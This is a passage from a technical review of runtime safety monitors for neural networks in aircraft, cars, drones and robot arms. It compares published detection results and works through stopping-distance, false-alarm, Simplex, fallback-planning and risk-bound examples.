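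The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images. (The team also reports that it found 78.1 percent of the runways. With exactly one runway per image, that would make at least 21.9 percent of the images wrong, so the two figures may come from different settings.)

The team tested three monitors, separately and together:

- The conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the approach cone.
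- The image-statistics monitor measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy, and rejects images with values that were extreme or absent in training.
- The box monitor checks the values in the last layer before the output for each runway the network detects, using boxes built from correct detections.

The last column of the table is not in the paper. It applies the formula above to the published figures.

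| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted images that are wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Conditions and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Conditions and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
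| Statistics and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, all three monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, but mostly by rejecting many images of every kind, including 39 percent of those the network got right. The network was still wrong on more than one in six of the images they accepted.

The image-statistics monitor did little better than random rejection. The network was wrong on 21.5 percent of the images it rejected and 19.9 percent of those it accepted, a difference that chance could easily produce in a test of this size. The network was wrong on 38 percent of the images the box monitor rejected, almost twice the average error rate, but that monitor still missed four out of five errors.

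The condition and box monitors together did as well on accepted images as all three monitors, with an availability cost of 0.203 instead of 0.311. Adding the image-statistics monitor therefore caused more false alarms on ordinary images without making the output more reliable.

The drop in availability makes the conditions monitor look somewhat worse than it is. About a fifth of the test images lie outside the approach cone, where the system isn't meant to work, so rejecting them is right even if the network finds the runway. Dario and colleagues still conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use with any of the monitors.

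### Noise, blur and fog

In a second experiment, the team added five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. The next table covers only the highest strength. The monitors' percentages are again calculated from the published measures.

| Corruption | Images the network got wrong | Statistics: wrong images rejected | Statistics: correct images rejected | Boxes: wrong images rejected | Boxes: correct images rejected |
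|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
| Noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The image-statistics monitor detects corruption, as its designers intended, but it doesn't separate the corrupted images the network handles correctly from those it gets wrong. It is still useful under strong noise, when the network is usually wrong and rejecting every image is sensible. It also rejected almost every image with the lightest noise, although the network handled most of them correctly. Dario and colleagues consider such false alarms acceptable because corrupted images are rare in practice.

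Under the strongest noise, the box monitor rejected 46 percent of the images the network got right but only 6 percent of those it got wrong. As a result, the network's error rate rose from 82 percent before monitoring to 89 percent among the images the monitor accepted.

The monitor may miss errors because it checks a vector of neuron values for each detected runway. If noise hides the runway and the network detects nothing, the monitor has no vector to check. It presumably accepts such an image, though Dario and colleagues don't specify this. When the network does find the runway, noise may still push the neuron values outside the monitor's boxes, which would explain the many false alarms. If the monitor rejected wrong detections as often as right ones, a rejection rate of 6 percent would mean that only about one wrong image in eight contained a detection. This explanation remains unconfirmed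 because Dario and colleagues don't report missed runways separately from badly drawn bounding boxes.

If this is correct, better boxes would not solve the problem. A runway should be visible when an aircraft is on approach, so a simple extra rule could reject any image in which the network finds none.

### Predicting failures of robot policies

For a robot arm, researchers usually count failed tasks instead of wrong outputs, because a single odd movement may do no harm. Römer and colleagues published a monitor in 2025 that combines a novelty score with an uncertainty score. It measures novelty with random network distillation, in which one small network has fixed random weights and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar observations, because the second network was not trained on them. To measure uncertainty,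 the monitor samples many possible action sequences from the policy, sorts the predicted hand positions into bins and computes their entropy. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the positions fall into a few bins and the entropy stays fairly low, even though the variance is high.

The team tested the monitor on sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object in simulation, and on folding a rope and pushing a chair with real robots. They caused failures by changing things such as block size or the chair's starting position. The monitor's balanced accuracy averaged 78 percent over the five tasks, compared with 74 percent for the entropy score alone and 67 percent for the novelty score alone. The best of the four existing methods tested, a novelty score based on the learned density of internal vectors, averaged 69 percent.

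Most of the improvement over existing methods came from the tasks on real robots. On each simulated task, at least one existing method did as well or slightly better. The team chose the threshold type and the number of time steps to combine based on results from these same tasks, so the averages may be somewhat optimistic.

The choice of alarm rule and threshold had a large effect:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs without a false alarm |
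|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Both scores are high | Simple time-varying | 91% | 65% |
| Either score is high | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% |
| Either score is high | Simple time-varying | 100% | 5% |

The main results use the simple time-varying threshold, which the team's proof about false alarms does not cover. The conformal band has a proven false alarm limit of 10 percent and the same balanced accuracy, but it misses 28 percent of failures, compared with 9 percent for the threshold. Its false alarms also exceeded the limit, because many of the successful test runs took place in altered conditions that the proof does not cover.

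### Disturbing a policy's weights

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, estimate uncertainty without training a second policy. They make four altered copies of a trained policy by changing some of its weight matrices W to

W + (σ/√d) ABᵀ,

where A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and σ sets the size of the change. The original and the four copies start from the same random noise, and the variance of their actions is the uncertainty score. Only the original policy controls the robot.

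The method is only loosely Bayesian because its random changes to the weights do not depend on the training data. A true posterior allows large changes to weights that the data barely determine and small changes to the others.

Lee and Har tested the score on 6,000 simulated runs of household tasks, in which they moved the objects, altered their appearance or changed the surroundings. They also trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black cup, in 30 successful and 20 failed runs. The table shows how often each score ranked a failed run above a successful one. The simulation figures are averages of the results for individual task sets.

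| Score | Objects moved | Surroundings changed | Appearance changed | Real arm, black cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cluster of internal vectors | 60% | 69% | 59% | 82% |
| Random network distillation | 72% | 77% | 72% | 95% |
| Variance of sampled actions | 77% | 79% | 88% | 80% |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 77% | 87% | 89% | 72% |
| Disagreement between altered copies | 84% | 84% | 92% | 86% |

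In simulation, the scores based on actions usually beat the two novelty scores, and disagreement between altered copies performed best on average. With thresholds set from 50 successful runs in undisturbed conditions, its balanced accuracy was 76 percent, compared with 71 percent for both scores based on sampled actions. The novelty scores were inconsistent. One of them, random network distillation, ranked failures correctly 97 percent of the time on one set of tasks with altered objects and 54 percent on another. As in the kernel-variance study, many unfamiliar scenes did not lead to failures.

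On the real arm, random network distillation did best, with a balanced accuracy of 91 percent, compared with 83 percent for the altered copies. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be a better sign of failure when a robot has only one task in a fairly constrained setting. The test had just 20 failures, all from a single change of cup, so the methods could easily rank differently in another test.

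The altered copies need no extra training, but choosing σ requires recorded failures. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where Lee and Har chose it using 20 successful and 10 failed runs with the green cup. At 0.3, the score ranked failures correctly only 40 percent of the time, worse than guessing. A team that copied the simulation setting to its own robot could therefore end up with a useless monitor.

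### Uncertainty scores and boxes on the same errors

These experiments don't show whether Bayesian scores or abstraction monitors catch more errors. Guérin and colleagues included boxes but no ensemble, dropout or other Bayesian score. The runway study also had no Bayesian score, and the two robot studies included uncertainty scores but no boxes.

In the two robot studies, the method most similar to a box monitor measures the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster of internal vectors. It had the lowest average balanced accuracy in both, at 61 percent in the 2025 study and 57 percent in Lee and Har's simulations. Unlike a box, it doesn't record how far the cluster extends along each neuron, so these results may not carry over to boxes.

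The runway detector would suit a direct comparison between an ensemble and the box monitor, since Dario and colleagues have published their code. A team could train five copies of the network with different random seeds, adjust the ensemble's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the boxes, and count how many of the detector's roughly 450 errors each monitor caught.

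## From a warning to a safe action

Catching an error prevents a crash only if there is still time to act. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 400/12 = 33.3 metres. If an obstacle is 40 metres away when the network first fails to detect it, the car can travel only 6.7 metres before it has to brake. That takes 0.33 seconds, or about three frames at ten frames a second.

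For an obstacle at distance d, the time available is

t = (d − v²/(2a)) / v,

and the network, the monitor and the brakes all use part of it. If the brakes engage after half a second, the car has 30 metres left and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 6 × 30) = 6.3 metres per second. After a full second, it hits at 12.6. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes 50 metres, so even an instant warning at 40 metres comes too late. Cheng and colleagues list reaction time among the main difficulties of monitoring perception for this reason.

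The car on the wet road has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) shows how to find such states in advance. The method starts from states in which every action could break a safety rule, then works backwards to find those that could lead there whatever the controller does. A shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, then keeps the system out of all these states. The rules can also limit speed, acceleration or jerk. For example, if passengers can tolerate braking at only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 66.7 metres to stop and must start braking much earlier.

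Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a monitor that gives an aircraft on a runway one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops. The graded warnings in the CARLA study work in a similar way. At 10 metres per second, the car in the example stops in 8.3 metres, so with an obstacle 40 metres away it has 3.2 seconds before it must brake, instead of 0.33 seconds at 20 metres per second. But gentle braking from 20 to 10 metres per second takes 50 metres, so the command to slow down has to come early, when the evidence is still weak.

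### The cost of false alarms

Acting on weak evidence causes more false alarms. At ten frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per frame produces 360 false alarms an hour.

An engineer can require three rejections in a row before the car reacts, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so false alarms can come in runs. Suppose each false alarm is followed by another with probability 0.9. The 360 false alarms then form about 36 runs an hour, and 29 of these last at least three frames, so the rule removes only a fifth of the interruptions. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, three in a row would occur with probability 0.01³, or about once in 28 hours.

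Waiting two extra frames for confirmation also takes 0.2 seconds, more than half of the 0.33 seconds available. If the monitor independently rejects each wrong output with probability 0.9, it raises at least one alarm within three frames 99.9 percent of the time, but it rejects all three only 73 percent of the time. Requiring three rejections in a row would therefore make about a quarter of the warnings come too late.

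Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured both late warnings and false alarms with simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy at regular points in each run, then later returned to these points and tried two responses. Either the policy carried on, or a fixed script first froze the arm, lowered and opened the gripper if necessary, and pulled the arm back. They counted a point as recoverable if, on a cautious estimate, either response had at least a 50% chance of success.

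In one set of altered tasks, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them contained a recoverable point if the policy carried on, and making the script available as well raised that number to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither response was likely to help at any point tested, so even a perfectly timed alarm would have achieved little without a better response. In some other conditions, the script made success less likely.

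The team also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford when its only response is to stop, reset the scene and start again. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches, and s the average cost it saves by ending a failing run early. Let f be the share of successful runs with a false alarm, and k the cost of restarting one of them. Acting on alarms is worthwhile if p·d·s is greater than (1 − p)·f·k, so the break-even rate is

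f* = p·d·s / ((1 − p)·k).

With p = 0.1, d = 1, s = 0.4 resets and k = 1.6 resets, f* is 2.8 percent. In the experiments, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worse than never intervening if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs. The real monitors did better on conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but their cost was not lower than that of never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

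These limits are strict partly because every failed run ended in a timeout, which wasted time but damaged nothing. If stopping a failing run prevented damage equivalent to 10 resets, the break-even rate in the example would rise to 69 percent. The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on how much harm a failure does and how disruptive the response is, as well as on how often the network fails.

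### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s, combines an advanced controller with a simpler one and a rule for switching between them. The advanced controller normally runs the system, but engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule, which are small enough to analyse. In a car, the advanced controller might be a neural network that steers, and the simple one might only be able to brake in a straight line.

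Simplex remains a standard proposal for learned controllers. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) applies it to autonomous systems that use deep learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes it the runtime layer of a research agenda.

The guarantee depends on switching while the simple controller can still recover. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller keeps the system safe. If detecting a problem and switching take a total time τ, every state that the advanced controller could reach within τ must lie in R. For the car, R contains the states with d ≥ v²/(2a).

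The calculation must allow for the worst behaviour of the advanced controller. If the car holds a constant 20 metres per second during a half-second delay, it must start to switch at least 43.3 metres from the obstacle. But a faulty network might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during the delay. The car would then cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 metres per second, and stopping from that speed takes another 38.5 metres. The switch must therefore start at least 48.9 metres away. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, notes that tuning the monitor for fewer false alarms uses up part of this margin.

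The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. Al-Eryani studies mobile networks, where the monitor relies partly on reports from phones that an attacker may control. If the attacker can falsify q measurements, the monitor can in general reconstruct the system's state only if any 2q measurements could be removed and the rest would still determine it. For example, with three sensors that measure the same distance, the monitor can identify one false reading because the other two agree, but with two sensors it cannot determine which reading is false. Al-Eryani proves that a Simplex monitor can work with somewhat less redundancy, because it only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on.

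A car can drive safely and still fail to do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces faults that make a car skip a required checkpoint or arrive too late while still driving safely. A monitor that checks only for immediate danger would not intervene in these cases, so the framework rejects commands after which the car could no longer complete its route in time.

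### Planning so that a fallback stays within reach

Simplex assumes that a safe fallback exists whenever it switches. A delivery drone that loses its camera can land, but not on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore changes how the drone flies before anything goes wrong. It uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

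Their method starts with a recovery set, which contains states where the vehicle can stay safe without the learned perception system. For the drone, these are states in which it has landed away from the road. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that uses only the sensors that still work if perception fails. The two plans must meet three conditions:

1. The fallback plan keeps the vehicle safe at every step, for all disturbances and perception errors within chosen limits.
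2. The fallback plan ends in the recovery set.
3. Both plans start with the same action.

The third condition matters because an alarm can come only after the vehicle has carried out that action. The vehicle has then already taken the first step of a valid fallback plan and can complete the rest. Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe if a valid plan exists at the start and the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first perception error that exceeds the limits.

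In a simulation, the drone had to cross a road. It slowed down and kept the landing area on the near side within reach until it found a path to the far side instead. Another drone, which looked for a landing place only after perception failed, crashed on the road. The drones had a perfect monitor, so this comparison tests only the planning.

A second simulation, of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, used a real monitor. Sinha and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings and then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. To calibrate the monitor, they took one anomaly score from each recorded run with an excessive error, at the moment when the error first occurred. If N recorded runs contain such an error, the probability that the aircraft stays safe for a whole run is at least

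1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D.

Here δ is the chosen risk, and D measures how much the errors in operation differ from the recorded ones. With N = 49, δ = 0.08 and D = 0, the guarantee is 90 percent. If D is 0.05, it falls to 85 percent. Nobody can put a tight limit on D without further assumptions, but D is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the team records its data with the same controller and a perfect monitor.

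The team recorded 100 runs for calibration and tested the monitor on 900 others. With a guaranteed risk of at most 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 percent of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. At a risk limit of 5 percent, false alarms were still close to zero.

The method cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief disturbance ends the run. Like other conformal thresholds, it also needs more recorded examples as the target rate falls. A risk of one in ten million would require about ten million recorded errors.

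### From error rates to accidents

Aviation targets are often that strict. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) aims for fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per flight hour, and approximates the rate as

λ_haz ≈ λ_FC (1 − C) + λ_monitor.

λ_FC is the rate of dangerous errors by the flight computer, C is the share that the monitor catches, and λ_monitor is the failure rate of the monitor's hardware. If λ_FC is 10⁻⁵ and λ_monitor is 10⁻⁸, the monitor must catch more than 99.1 percent of the errors.

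The box monitor in the runway-detection study caught only about a fifth of the network's errors. If it caught the same share of dangerous errors, the network would be allowed at most about 1.1 dangerous errors in ten million hours, so the monitor would hardly relax the requirement on the network.

The formula leaves out delays and harmful false alarms. According to Al-Eryani's summary, a 2026 paper by Kaczmarek includes both by treating the monitor as a stochastic sensor, with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of detection delays. Kaczmarek derives a bound on the risk of failure over a limited period.

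A simplified bound shows how these quantities combine. Suppose λ dangerous errors occur per hour. The monitor misses a share m of them and detects a share l too late, and the fallback fails in a share b. False alarms occur φ times per hour, and each causes an accident with probability h. The probability of an accident in T hours is then at most

T × [λ(m + l + b) + φh].

Let λ be 0.01, m 0.05, l 0.02, b 0.01 and h 0.0001. The first term is then 0.0008 per hour. With 360 false alarms an hour, the second is 0.036, so unnecessary braking is 45 times as dangerous as the errors that the monitor fails to handle. If false alarms are independent, requiring three warnings in a row reduces φ to 0.036, which makes the second term almost zero. Even if the rule raises l to 0.27, as in the earlier example, the total falls from about 0.037 to 0.0033.

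Such a calculation can be far too optimistic if it uses averages. Suppose a tenth of all driving takes place in fog, where the network makes 0.2 dangerous errors an hour and the monitor misses 90 percent of them. In clear weather, the network makes 0.01 errors an hour and the monitor misses 10 percent. Multiplying the average error rate by the miss rate averaged over driving time gives 0.005 missed errors an hour, but the true figure is 0.019. The bound also assumes that the monitor's error rates are stable, and Al-Eryani points out that this assumption fails when an attacker chooses the measurements.

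### Tracking the state over time

Requiring several rejections in a row is a crude way to combine evidence from successive frames. A hidden Markov model does this more precisely. It describes a system that moves between states with certain probabilities, while the monitor receives only noisy observations of those states. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses a related model to estimate the current risk from a sequence of observations.

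Suppose an aircraft is about to land, and a vehicle may drive onto the runway. In each time step, a clear runway becomes occupied with probability 0.1, and an occupied one becomes clear with probability 0.2. The camera reports a vehicle with probability 0.8 if one is there and 0.1 if not. If the runway was clear at the start, one report of a vehicle raises the probability that it is occupied to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47.

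A second report raises the probability to 0.86, while a report of a clear runway lowers it to 0.14. The monitor can compare this probability with a threshold at every step, so it reacts faster to strong evidence than to weak. To estimate the risk of a collision, it weights the probability of each state by the danger in that state.

The result depends on transition probabilities that engineers rarely know exactly. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval learned from simulated runs. The monitor reports the highest risk that any values in these intervals allow. For example, if a clear runway becomes occupied with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, the first report gives a risk of 0.67 instead of 0.47.

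Skurka and colleagues prove that this monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor would, provided the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. During learning, a program finds where the monitor performs poorly and collects more data there. Given the same amount of data, these monitors were safer and more accurate than classifiers trained directly on the observations.

Engineers still have to list the states and the possible transitions in advance. If the model contains vehicles but no overturned trailers, the intervals don't account for trailers. The ideal monitor can also be wrong, because it relies on the same noisy observations.

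*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes how to check a finished monitor against the model. A sequence of observations is a missed alarm if its risk is high enough to be unsafe but the monitor raises no alarm, and a false alarm if its risk is low enough to be safe but the monitor raises one. A program can search all sequences up to a chosen length for both kinds of error. These definitions suit a monitor that tracks risk, because a warning can be correct even if no accident follows.

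### Different responses to different causes

A monitor that detects a problem may still trigger the wrong response. A robot with noisy sensors needs better measurements, but when a robot's load is heavier than expected, its measurements are fine and its movements have different effects. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scores and responses for these two cases.

The first score is the Mahalanobis distance between the current observation and those from normal operation. If it is too high, the system obtains a cleaner observation. The second score comes from five networks that predict how each action will change the next observation. If the average prediction differs too much from what happens, the system reduces the robot's commands by 30 percent. Kumar and colleagues trained these networks with noisy observations but clean targets, so that sensor noise alone has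 little effect on the second score.

The two scores are called aleatoric and epistemic, but neither follows the usual definition. The aleatoric score measures how unfamiliar an observation is, so it can be high even for a perfectly accurate observation of a new situation. The two scores were nearly uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.048) for detections in a video-tracking task, but this may not hold for the robot.

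In simulation, with both kinds of disturbance at once, the robot completed its task in 80.4 percent of runs. A version that applied both responses whenever either score was high succeeded in 59.4 percent, and the policy without a monitor in 44.6 percent. When only the dynamics changed, the combined version did worse than the policy without a monitor in every condition tested. Cleaning up an accurate observation should do little harm, so the worse results probably came from reducing the commands too often.

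The cleaner observations came from the simulator, which took five new noisy readings of the true state and averaged them. A real robot has no access to the true state and would need a filter, which might not work as well. Reducing commands is also not always safe. If the car's braking were reduced by 30 percent, from 6 to 4.2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance would grow from 33.3 to 47.6 metres, and it would hit the obstacle 40 metres away.

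### When many fallbacks trigger together

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can be dangerous for a fleet. Suppose 200 cars in a city use the same network and monitor, and each spends 0.1 percent of its time stopped after an alarm. If the alarms are independent, an average of 0.2 cars are stopped at any moment, and traffic can drive around them. If all the alarms come from the same cause, such as low sun or a faulty software update, the average is the same, but all 200 cars stop together for 0.1 percent of the time and may block junctions and ambulances.

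Handing control to a person has a similar limit. If five remote operators each take two minutes per car, the last of the 200 cars waits 80 minutes. In a test with a single car, the wait would be two minutes at most.

Results from separate cars, even if they look independent, do not establish that a fallback the cars share is safe. Engineers can trigger the fallback in many simulated vehicles at once and check whether the vehicles leave a lane free. They can also choose recovery sets that account for other vehicles, so that a car passes through a junction before it stops.

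### Assurance guidance and a runway case

In 2021, the aviation regulator EASA published its first usable guidance on machine learning, for systems that assist a person. EASA asks applicants to assess the whole system's safety, record the conditions covered by the training data and give measurable evidence that the network generalises. Applicants must then decide whether this evidence is enough or more risk mitigation is needed. A runtime monitor is one such mitigation, but it does not replace the other evidence.

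*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) applies this guidance to an unmanned aircraft in a NASA case study. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its heading, and a simple controller steers the aircraft. The monitor follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard that describes a Simplex-like arrangement. In this arrangement, separately certified conventional software checks the untrusted network and switches to an assured fallback if necessary.

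He and Schumann list 28 requirements for the monitor to check. Some describe the operating conditions. For example, the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., because the training images were all taken at 9 a.m. and the aircraft's afternoon shadow on the runway causes the network to make errors. Other requirements say that the network's output must not jump around or stay frozen for long. If the aircraft is already well to the right of the centre line, it must not point further to the right for more than ten seconds.

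The monitor tolerates short, infrequent violations because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms. It reads its signals once a second, which may be fast enough for a slow-moving aircraft but would be too slow for the car with 0.33 seconds to react.

The monitor can switch between two networks before it resorts to the fallback. One performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the camera lens, while the other is less sensitive to dirt. A further requirement limits how often the system may switch, because repeated switching could disturb the aircraft. For the same reason, He and Schumann phase out the old controller gradually.

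Many of these rules have thresholds derived from simulated runs of about three minutes each, so those thresholds are only as reliable as the simulator. None of the rules uses neuron values or a Bayesian uncertainty estimate, so the runway case does not cover the internal monitoring that Valentin and colleagues describe.

Goodloe, a NASA researcher, argues that runtime checks can protect a system only if engineers can trust the checks. For a box monitor, engineers could use ordinary methods to verify that the program compares each neuron value with the correct limits. But those limits come from training data and the values come from the uncertified network, so the boxes could still miss a dangerous error even if the comparison code is correct.
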